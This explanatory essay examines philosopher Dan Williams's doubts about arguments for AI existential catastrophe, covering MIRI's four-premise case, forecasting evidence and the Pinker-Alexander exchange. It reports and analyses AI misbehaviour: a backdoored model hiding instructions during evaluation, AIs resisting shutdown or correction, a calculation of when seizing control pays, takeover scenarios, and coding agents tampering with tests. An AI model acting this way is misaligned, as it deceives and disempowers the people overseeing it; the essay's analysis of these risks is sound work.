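# Dan Williams's doubts about arguments for AI existential catastrophe

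## Dan Williams and the argument for AI catastrophe

Dan Williams is a philosopher at the University of Sussex who writes the newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition* and hosts its podcast. Since 2025 he has often written and spoken about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some researchers think this is likely unless governments intervene. Williams takes them seriously but doubts much of what they expect, above all how soon they expect it.

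The worry is mostly about systems that do not yet exist, particularly superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, from proving theorems to running a political campaign. The leading AI companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and the people who fear catastrophe think superintelligence would follow soon after. Some AI researchers share this fear. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited scientists in AI, signed it.

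### Williams's work

Williams came to AI from the study of belief, persuasion and misinformation, where he had often argued that the public was more alarmed than the evidence justified. In July 2025 he called the evidence that social media broke America "surprisingly weak" in *Conspicuous Cognition*. On the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* in January 2026, he recalled that many people blamed fake news for the rise of right-wing populism after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. Researchers then found that outright fabrication was rare, and some responded by widening "misinformation" to include reporting that is true but selective. Williams said this broader definition makes the word "analytically useless" because it covers too many different things.

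His main publications on AI and its risks so far are these:

- 19 August 2025: *Will AI Change Everything?*, a conversation with Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who became his regular co-host. In the introduction Williams calls AI the likely "biggest story of our era" and expects it to transform societies over several decades.
- 7 September 2025: *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the syllabus of his ten-week undergraduate course at Sussex. Two of the ten weeks go to the question of whether AI poses an unprecedented existential risk or is one more technology in human history.
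- 18 September 2025: Conspicuous Cognition's *AI Sessions #1*, in which he and Shevlin compare the view of AI as a normal technology with the view of it as a superintelligent alien species.
- April and May 2026: three podcast episodes on neighbouring subjects. Robert Long, who runs the AI welfare nonprofit Eleos AI, discussed whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The astronomer David Kipping discussed what superintelligence would imply about the apparent absence of alien civilisations. In the last of the three, on AI consciousness, Williams counted himself among those "blown away" by the apparent understanding of current systems.
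- 2026: podcast interviews with three people whom he regards as reasonable sceptics, namely the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.
- 22 November 2026: *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, his fullest statement, in which he doubts the speed and scale of the change that safety advocates predict but not its direction.

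### The argument in *The Problem*

Much of what Williams doubts appears in its starkest form in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. Its conclusion is that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The argument has four premises:

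1. AI ability has no ceiling at the human level.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

The argument that AI will not stall at human ability rests partly on its track record. In the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player in three days without seeing a single human game. The rest of the argument concerns hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computer memory can be vastly larger than a brain's. MIRI argues that evolution could enlarge the human brain only so far, because a wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright, whereas a company can sometimes give an AI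 ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. On this view, AI will reach the ability of the best human scientist, and there is no particular reason for its progress to stop there for long.

In the premise about goals, MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. The standard example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program. It plans many moves ahead, replans at once when an opponent spoils its plan, and never eases off out of mercy, but it doesn't want anything in the human sense.

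MIRI argues that market demand will make a superintelligence goal-oriented. Customers want AI that can finish long, complicated jobs. Because unexpected problems arise, an AI can finish such jobs only if it is good at getting round obstacles and stays on task. That combination is what MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour, so MIRI concludes that developers cannot make AI useful in this way without also making it pursue goals. As early evidence, MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned at greater length than its predecessors and stuck to its tasks more persistently.

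None of this is alarming if the AI system's goals are good. The fear is that the system will be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or dispositions its makers did not intend. MIRI gives several reasons to expect this. The most basic is that engineers write a learning procedure, which adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, instead of writing the network's goals directly. Nobody can then reliably tell from the finished network what its goals are.

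Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal, and a failure looks like the folk tale in which a wish comes true too literally. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the deeper problem, since developers can't yet give an AI the goal they choose, whether good or bad. Its main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on one simple target, passing on their genes, but produced creatures who care about sweet and fatty food, among many other things. A sweet tooth tracked good nutrition well enough until people invented junk food. Similarly, MIRI expects training to leave an AI with stand-ins for the intended goal, which match it in familiar conditions but diverge from it once the AI is clever enough to find new options.

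Good behaviour in tests would not show that an AI shares its makers' aims, because an AI that was biding its time would behave the same way while its makers were watching. MIRI compares such an AI to a tiger that has learned to connect certain acts with the whip, and so doesn't eat its trainer, without coming to care about the trainer's survival. MIRI also cites the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers trained secret instructions into a model. The model hid the instructions during evaluation and reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie to improve its chances of release.

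The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. It is meant to answer the objection that a mind so much cleverer than ours would surely work out what is right and then do it. Stockfish, for example, gives each position a score and looks for moves that raise it. If a programmer reversed the score, the same search could look for ways to lose, with equal skill. The thesis removes an objection to the premise that a superintelligence's goals would probably be wrong, but it shows only that a brilliant mind *can* have terrible goals, not that it is likely to. To show that it is likely, MIRI relies on the points about training. *The Problem* does not use the term, but it makes a closely related point when it warns that docility and goal agreement "don't come for free with high capability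 levels".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in his 2012 paper "The superintelligent will", which is also a standard source for its companion thesis, instrumental convergence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, sets out a rival view and cites Bostrom's paper as an example of the tendency it opposes, treating AI as something like a separate species.

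Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to open a children's hospital both need money and both need to stay alive. MIRI applies this to machines. An AI with the harmless-sounding goal of moving a ball up a hill has a reason to get past anyone who stands in the way, just as it would get past a wall. It also has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't move the ball if it is switched off. It even has a reason to resist correction, because if its makers gave it a new goal, the old one would probably go unmet.

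This supports the premise that wrong goals would be lethal. If nearly every goal leads to the same means, then nobody has to predict which wrong goal a superintelligence will end up with in order to predict that it will seek resources and control. MIRI describes three ways in which people could die as a result:

- The AI takes what people need to live. Air, water, sunlight and farmland are all matter or energy that it could put to some other use.
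- The AI removes people as rivals. If nothing else, humans could build a second superintelligence with different goals.
- The AI kills people as a side effect. Machinery that copies itself could grow so fast that its waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

None of the three involves hatred. MIRI compares humans to the crabgrass that builders clear from a construction site without a thought.

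MIRI also argues that a superintelligence would have the means to act on its motives and would win. It asks the reader to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about 192 years of work each week, which MIRI rounds to two centuries of scientific progress. It admits that real progress would be slower, because experiments take time however fast one thinks. But it argues that a fast thinker would plan as the designers of a space probe do, with cheap simulations and few tests, and would favour very small machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run quickly. MIRI expects the resulting contest to resemble one between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one.

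Some economists reason that a superintelligence might keep humans around as trading partners, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law doesn't protect the weaker party when the stronger one gains more by taking than by trading, much as people stopped trading with horses after the car arrived.

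### Why speed matters

*The Problem* has no separate premise about speed, but speed matters throughout its argument. At the time of writing, MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades. MIRI also expects the last stage of progress to be quick because of recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which speeds up further progress. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

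A fast transition is dangerous because it leaves little time to correct mistakes. Engineers get today's AI systems to behave by trial and error, releasing a system, seeing how it fails and adjusting it. MIRI thinks that many of the problems peculiar to superintelligence will not show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try", its term for the first occasion on which failure could be fatal. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, there is almost no time to study the nearly dangerous systems, build defences or persuade governments to act.

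There are two separate claims here, and one can accept either without the other. The first is that the transition will be fast. The second is that an AI's good conduct when it has no real chance of seizing power is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had one. MIRI compares this to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game, while the candidate knows they are being watched, which would not show whether they would abuse real power. A slow transition would give researchers years to study weaker systems and governments time to react, but it would not by itself prevent an AI from eventually having a first real opportunity to take over.

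### Three questions

People who argue about "AI doom" often talk past one another because the argument contains three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is how capable AI will become, and how soon. Recursive self-improvement and the missing ceiling on capability bear on this question, and the evidence comes from benchmarks, hardware trends and the history of technology. The second is what a very capable AI would aim at, which covers the premises that it would pursue goals and that those goals would be wrong. The evidence here comes from how training works and how trained systems behave. The third is whether wrong aims would end in catastrophe, which depends on instrumental convergence and on how well the rest of the world could resist.

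The answers combine by multiplication. Let S stand for the arrival of superintelligence, W for its having the wrong goals and C for catastrophe as a result. Then

P(S and W and C) = P(S) × P(W given S) × P(C given S and W).

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. For extinction by this route to be that likely, each of the three factors must also be above 90 per cent. Giving each factor 70 per cent yields a total of about 34 per cent, and giving each 50 per cent yields 12.5 per cent. People who share the worry differ about this much. Hinton has offered a 10 per cent chance over twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and in April 2024 he put his own estimate of the existential threat above 50 per cent.

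Speed affects the result through two conditional terms in the formula, not as a separate factor. A faster transition raises P(W given S), because developers have less time to find and fix wrong goals, and P(C given S and W), because everyone else has less time to prepare.

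## Doubts about how fast and how powerful AI will become

Most of Williams's doubts concern P(S), the chance that superintelligence arrives, and especially how soon. He set them out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* on 22 November 2026. "Crazy AI people" is his affectionate name for the many AI and AI safety workers, rationalists and effective altruists who expect AI to transform the world very soon.

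### Three claims about direction and speed

Williams calls their shared outlook the "superintelligence perspective". People who hold it expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, with AI doing most of the work of building better AI and progress speeding up dramatically. They expect this to quickly produce superintelligence, and they think superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Electricity and the internet, by comparison, took decades to change how people live.

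To show the scale of this last claim, Williams links to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, and describes a century of technological progress squeezed into a decade. At that pace, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet would all have arrived within ten years. Forethought thinks such a period could bring much longer healthy lives and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, but could also bring new weapons and a takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence.

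Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments challenge only the views about speed and scale.

| | Direction | Speed and scale | What the sceptic expects instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does more and more of the work of building AI | Most of it within a few years, with a dramatic speed-up | A slower loop |
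| Superintelligence | AI overtakes people at more and more tasks | Far beyond the best humans at virtually everything, soon after the loop starts | More uneven and less powerful systems |
| Transformation | AI changes how people live and work | A century of progress in a decade, or unprecedented economic growth | More gradual change |

Somebody who expects AI to do most AI research by 2045 agrees with the direction of the first claim and rejects its speed.

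### The evidence Williams accepts

Williams says that persuasive arguments and plausible extrapolations support the superintelligence perspective, and he does not think it is a fraud or a fantasy. He gives several kinds of evidence for it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. A "two-hour" AI completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI itself needs. Williams reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024.

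METR's measure is a limited guide to superintelligence. It uses a 50% success rate, which would be too low for most jobs, and it covers certain software tasks rather than cognitive work in general. Still, the steeper trend is some evidence against the expectation that progress would slow down after 2024.

Williams also cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is the essay's most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that the process has started at one leading company.

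AI could improve itself without setting off runaway growth in its intelligence. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes a "singularity hypothesis" according to which self-improvement keeps accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than its makers.

Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each new generation doubles the pace of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next three take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and all four are finished in under two years. But if the easy ideas run out and each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, the gains cancel out and four generations take four years. AI does more and more of the work in both cases. METR's finding that progress nearly doubled is good evidence that AI can speed up research, but we can't infer from a single speed-up whether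 further ones will outpace the growing difficulty.

The results in mathematics are more spectacular. In the week of the essay, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had worked with Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Others have since verified the proof, which Williams says might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Earlier in 2026, AI had produced a computer-checked solution to another Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. It had also found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software.

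These achievements show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that it will soon be superhuman at "virtually every" task, because results in mathematics and software security are unusually easy to check. A computer can check a proof, and a tester can confirm a security hole by breaking in through it. It takes far longer to find out whether a foreign policy was wise or a drug is safe, so AI may improve more slowly at such work, which would fit the sceptic's prediction of uneven systems. The best reply is that AI research is also fairly easy to check, since developers can train a small model and see whether it scores better. AI research, which drives the loop, may therefore be one of the fields where AI advances fastest.

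Williams thinks the forecasting record also seems to favour the crazy AI people over many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote a story in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has proved surprisingly accurate.

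The superforecasters' miss should not count for too much by itself. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 tries, and anyone who looks back over many scenarios will find a few that came true. A good record of forecasting capabilities also does not guarantee good forecasts of economic growth or everyday life. But careful forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and in this case that method seems to have produced badly wrong forecasts. Williams opens his own case with a doubt based on the same method.

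### Responsible scepticism and stronger kinds

Williams says he gravitates towards "responsible AI scepticism", which doubts the superintelligence perspective but acknowledges how rapidly AI is improving. Responsible sceptics don't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or deny their obvious abilities. They also don't confidently predict that deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI, is about to stall. Most fundamentally, they don't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce.

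On his podcast in May 2026, Williams called current models "shockingly intelligent" and found it remarkable how little attention people had paid when AI passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Two months earlier, in an episode called *Time To Start Panicking About AI?*, Shevlin had said that the time to panic was five years ago. Williams answered that panic, like any emotion, is productive only if it rests on an accurate understanding of what is happening, and he found that understanding missing from much of the discussion.

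The computer scientist Cal Newport goes much further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026), he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid the technical questions. Newport may be right that important inventions are still missing. But METR's November assessment makes it harder to treat recursive self-improvement as only a story, since AI already appears to be speeding up the search for those inventions at one company.

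The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called it "completely baseless" to say that AI is likely to become smarter than us by 2030. She argues that nobody can specify the operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than a human, and that if people knew how, they would already have done it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard every prediction of a new invention would be baseless until somebody had made it. He quotes the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb on a Stone Age forecaster who ought to predict the wheel but could describe one only by more or less inventing it.

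Häggström's argument is stronger than hers. Recent AI history also counts against her view, because the engineers behind AlphaGo Zero built a superhuman Go player without first having to write down its operations.

Williams's scepticism is more modest than either of these. He admits he knows of no knockdown argument against the superintelligence perspective, and he considers how likely it is to be true.

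### Default scepticism

Williams begins his case with what he calls "default scepticism", which concerns our priors, or what we should expect before looking at the specific evidence. He argues that crazy things rarely happen, and supporters of the superintelligence perspective predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years. Their view therefore starts with a low probability, and they need extraordinary evidence to raise it.

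It is sensible to start with a presumption against arguments that the world is about to end or be reborn. People have predicted this for thousands of years, often with arguments that their listeners could not fault, and the world has carried on. Someone who judged every such argument without that presumption would have believed many false things.

How low the prior should be depends on what one compares AI with. It is tiny if AI is compared with failed prophecies and larger if AI is compared with earlier technologies, though these suggest a slow transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies in the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and stress that calling AI normal does not understate its impact. AI could also be compared with the origin of farming and the Industrial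 Revolution. Such transformations are very rare but do happen, and they would have sounded absurd to most people who lived before them.

A similar dispute appears in the comments on *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in a given one is very small. But an average over all decades is a poor guide to the 2020s, which, unlike the 1320s, have computers, enormous investment in AI and programs that prove famous theorems. It would be a fair prior only for someone who knew nothing about the decade in question.

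The strongest reply to default scepticism accepts the low prior and asks how long it can survive the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the prior is 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, evidence with a ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 9 per cent, and a ratio of 100 raises it to just over 50 per cent. If the prior is one in ten thousand, a ratio of 100 raises it only to about 1 per cent.

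The "extraordinary evidence" needed to overcome a very low prior can look quite ordinary, and people rely on such evidence all the time. The chance that a lottery will draw one particular set of numbers is one in many millions, yet we believe the newspaper that prints them the next morning, because it would be very unlikely to print exactly those numbers if the machine had drawn others.

Whether the evidence about AI is strong enough depends on which rival view it is tested against. The mathematical results of 2026 would be astonishing if AI were only fancy autocomplete, so they all but refute that view. But responsible scepticism already expects rapid improvement. If, again as an illustration, the year's results had a 60 per cent chance under the superintelligence perspective and a 20 per cent chance under responsible scepticism, the ratio would be only 3, which would raise a prior of 1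 per cent to about 3 per cent. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may do little to settle the argument between the two, since both expected AI to get much better at mathematics and disagreed mainly about when.

Evidence about speed distinguishes between them better. Longer doubling times since 2024, or AI tools that made no difference to the pace of AI research, would have counted strongly against the superintelligence perspective. Instead, doubling times have shortened, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. These findings are the right kind of evidence and both favour the advocates, but two findings from one organisation are not extraordinary evidence for a transformed world. Default scepticism is a good reason to begin with doubt, but that reason gets weaker each time a measurement of this kind favours the advocates.

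### From intelligence to effects

A very intelligent system might still change the world slowly. In a December 2025 podcast episode about education, Williams distinguished what AI could do for learning from what it will actually do, which he said may depend on social structures and on how conscientious and motivated people are. He called it "absolutely insane" that many universities still assessed students with essays written at home when students had constant access to machines that wrote much better than they did.

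The example fits the idea of gradual transformation, although he was not talking about superintelligence. ChatGPT had been available for three years and everyone in higher education knew about it, but many institutions had barely adapted, and a more intelligent chatbot would not have changed their exam regulations.

In the same example, however, students took up the new tools at once, without waiting for their universities. A company that uses AI to do AI research can move as quickly, because it needs no permission from a slow institution to change how its own engineers work. Advocates would add that a superintelligence could act for itself, as MIRI's imagined nation of fast-thinking scientists does, instead of waiting for people to use it. Slow institutions are therefore a good reason to expect gradual change in schools, hospitals and courts, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow feedback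 loop inside an AI company.

In January 2026 Williams and Shevlin devoted an episode of the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. The podcast's published summary, which doesn't attribute points to either man, says that they expect incremental progress rather than a sudden breakthrough, and that AI could be transformative without being AGI. The second point differs from the superintelligence perspective, in which transformation follows from superintelligence. If less capable systems can transform an economy, doubting superintelligence isn't enough reason to expect little change over the next decade.

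### How large the disagreement is

People can agree that AI will become more capable and still disagree widely about how fast. Suppose an AI can complete software tasks one working day long. If that length doubles every 7 months, it grows about 11-fold in two years, to roughly two working weeks. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 116-fold over the same period, to more than five months. The first system could take over a well-defined piece of a project, while the second could perhaps take over the whole project.

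The gap looks smaller if one compares when AI would reach a given level. A working year is about 250 days, so going from one day to one working year requires about eight doublings. That would take four years and eight months at the slower rate and two years and four months at the faster one. The difference could determine whether a government that needs several years to pass a law and set up a regulator has one in time. Both calculations assume that the trend continues, and the rate has already changed once since 2019.

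In August 2025 Williams expected AI to transform societies over several decades. Neither of these two rates would explain so long a wait. Even at the slower rate, in under eight years AI would be able to do tasks as long as a forty-year career. Anyone who expects the change to take decades must therefore think that the trend will slow down, or that success at long software tasks will take much longer to change the rest of the world.

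## Doubts about AI goals and the step from misalignment to catastrophe

A superintelligence would be dangerous only if it had the wrong goals and could act on them. The formula represents these conditions with the terms P(W given S) and P(C given S and W). They matter for Williams because he does not treat very capable AI as a remote prospect. Talking to the political scientist Alexander Kustov on his podcast in 2026, Williams said there was "definitely a chance" that by 2030 AI would be able to replace people in everything they do with their minds. His views on the two conditions are harder to establish than his views on how soon such AI might arrive.

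### Williams on goals and power

In the first *AI Sessions* episode, in September 2025, Williams and Shevlin discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the notes that Conspicuous Cognition published with the episode, Williams distinguishes whether future AI systems could cause human extinction from whether they would "want" to. These are separate questions because a system could have the ability without the desire, as a pathogen can kill millions of people without wanting anything, or the desire without the ability.

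Williams raises both questions in the notes but answers neither. His reading list includes the Yudkowsky and Soares book and the "AI 2027" scenario, but also Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* and, as further reading, David Pinsof's essay "AI Doomerism is Bullshit". The list shows which arguments he thought worth discussing, but not which persuaded him.

He came closer to the subject in May 2026, when he and Shevlin discussed whether it would be acceptable to design AI that genuinely loved being our servant. Williams was sympathetic to the view that it would be, and Shevlin much less so. This is an ethical view that assumes we could build such a system, so someone could hold it and still accept MIRI's premise that developers don't know how to.

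None of the three claims that Williams disputes in his November 2026 essay is about what a superintelligence would want. The essay does bear on whether a misaligned AI could win, because Williams says that sceptical arguments point to a superintelligence "more uneven and less powerful" than its proponents expect. Applied to catastrophe, the doubt would run like this:

1. A misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe only if it can overcome, or get round, everyone who would try to stop it.
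2. The AI that people actually build will be more uneven and less powerful than advocates expect.
3. So a misaligned AI is less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than advocates think.

Only the second step comes from Williams. If it is right, it makes the catastrophe premise less certain but does not refute it. An uneven AI might be weak at politics but superb at hacking, and hacking alone could be enough to do terrible damage. Part of the doubt also applies to P(S), since a system too uneven to beat the best humans at virtually everything is not a superintelligence.

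### Pinker on the desire for power

Williams interviewed Pinker about AI doom and consciousness in 2026, and he names Pinker in the November essay as a responsible sceptic. Unlike Williams's doubts about speed, Pinker's best-known argument, from *Enlightenment Now* (2018), directly challenges the premise about dangerous goals.

Pinker argues there that intelligence is the ability to find new means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. Humans often want to dominate their rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped our desires along with our intelligence. He thinks we wrongly assume that any intelligent system must have these desires because we have both ourselves. In his view, engineers could just as well build something like the shmoos, creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that cheerfully cook themselves for people to eat.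 In a 2022 debate, discussed under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

He is right that intelligence doesn't produce ambition by itself. Stockfish, for example, has no goals beyond chess. But MIRI doesn't claim otherwise. Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear catastrophe accept. If goals come from somewhere other than intelligence, a superintelligence could be domineering or obliging, depending on its training.

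Pinker's reassurance therefore depends heavily on the contrast between evolved minds and designed ones. Soares rejects that contrast. His interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), discusses AI systems as things "grown" and not "crafted", and the "alien drives" that emerge from training. Pinker still has a point, because training is not a struggle among rivals for food and mates, and it has no obvious reason to produce a desire for status. But training does reward whatever gets a task done, which may leave a system with habits that nobody chose. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people who want power.

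Pinker's argument removes one bad reason for expecting AI to have dangerous goals, which makes the premise less certain for anyone who relied on that reason. It does not remove the better reasons, which concern training.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, co-wrote "AI 2027". By Pinker's account, Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker refused six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates a "spectator sport" and a poor way to find out what is true. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses human bodies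 as raw material.

Pinker also listed four arguments in the letter. The first is that people who fear doom wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans and then to an omniscient machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn many facts about the world only by observation and experiment.

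In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will pass us. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that this will happen just below human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, and psychologists have found something similar in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

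Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that if a table had two trophies on it and someone added another, language models could not say how many there were. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 got it right. In 2023 Pinker said of the models at the time, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

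Alexander makes a much stronger case than Pinker on whether AI will keep improving across the board. Pinker's point about knowledge still holds, because even a system cleverer than any chemist may have to test a new drug to learn what it does in the body. But a superintelligence doesn't have to be omniscient, only far more capable than we are. This part of the exchange is about how capable AI will become and what it could do with its abilities, so it doesn't affect the argument about the desire for power.

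This raises a question about whether Pinker fits Williams's category of "responsible" sceptics, which excludes those who claim AI can't do things it is clearly on track to do. If Alexander reports Pinker's older remarks fairly, Pinker didn't meet that standard in 2022, even if his present views do.

Williams and Pinker both doubt the superintelligence perspective, but Williams treats its supporters with more respect. He writes that it would be wrong to dismiss their view, partly because many very smart and well-informed people take it seriously. This doesn't strictly contradict Pinker, who applies the word "preposterous" to stories of extinction, not to forecasts of rapid progress. It is also unclear whether Williams accepts the argument about domination. He is "broadly sympathetic" to the reasons behind responsible scepticism, but he may not endorse every argument of every sceptic on the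 list.

### Power as a means

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on 23 November, begins with the darker of the two endings of "AI 2027". An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors. Consensus-1 kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to its expansion, so the story does not depend on a lust for domination.

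An AI can have a reason to seek power without any drive for dominance, as long as power would help it finish its task. This is instrumental convergence, and the reader who discussed Pinker's 2022 debate with Aaronson thought Pinker had missed it.

How good a reason depends on the task and on the odds. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if it stays within its limits. If it seizes control of everything that might interfere, and succeeds, its chance rises to 99 per cent. If the attempt fails, its operators shut it down and the task never gets done. Let p be the probability that the seizure succeeds. Then seizing control serves the task better only if

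0.99 × p > 0.90,

which means that p must be above about 91 per cent. Now give the AI a much more ambitious task, which it has only a 10 per cent chance of completing within its limits. Seizing control becomes the better plan as soon as p is above about 10 per cent.

Grabbing power is a foolish plan, then, for a weak system with a modest task, which may be why the idea sounds so silly when applied to today's software. But the chance of success rises as AI becomes more capable. The same goal could give a system no reason to rebel one year and a strong reason a few years later.

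The calculation assumes that the AI cares only about the task. If it also cared about staying within its permissions, it would count the seizure itself as a loss and might refuse however good the odds were. Similarly, most employees would not rob a bank to meet a sales target, even if they were sure of getting away with it.

People disagree about whether developers can reliably train an AI to be like that. In a September 2025 lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how researchers might do it, though he added that the non-technical parts of the problem are crucial too. MIRI thinks nobody can do it with anything like current methods. Instrumental convergence therefore shows that Pinker's argument fails as a general reassurance, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably seek power, which depends on how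 training turns out.

### Agents that cheat

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, sometimes cheat. Researchers have repeatedly caught coding agents tampering with the tests meant to check their code instead of fixing the code. Developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, so it is direct evidence that training can leave a system with dispositions its makers did not intend, which is misalignment in the broad sense.

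Cheating of this kind is much weaker evidence of catastrophe, because a system that takes a forbidden shortcut may have learned only that shortcuts score well. MIRI's premise requires an AI to pursue a wrong goal persistently over a long period, and cheating on separate tasks is not evidence that it would.

### Getting power and keeping it

An AI that sought power would still have to overcome governments, armies, engineers who can switch off data centres, and other AI systems, some of them built to catch it. Pinker's point about knowledge is stronger here than it was against the possibility of superintelligence. An AI couldn't rehearse defeating humanity, so its plan would have to work the first time in an unpredictable world. Returns to intelligence may also diminish, a possibility that the writer Richard Hanania discusses in an article on AI alignment and then in emails with Pinker, published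 as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. If each gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in power, an AI could be far more intelligent than any general but only somewhat better at winning wars.

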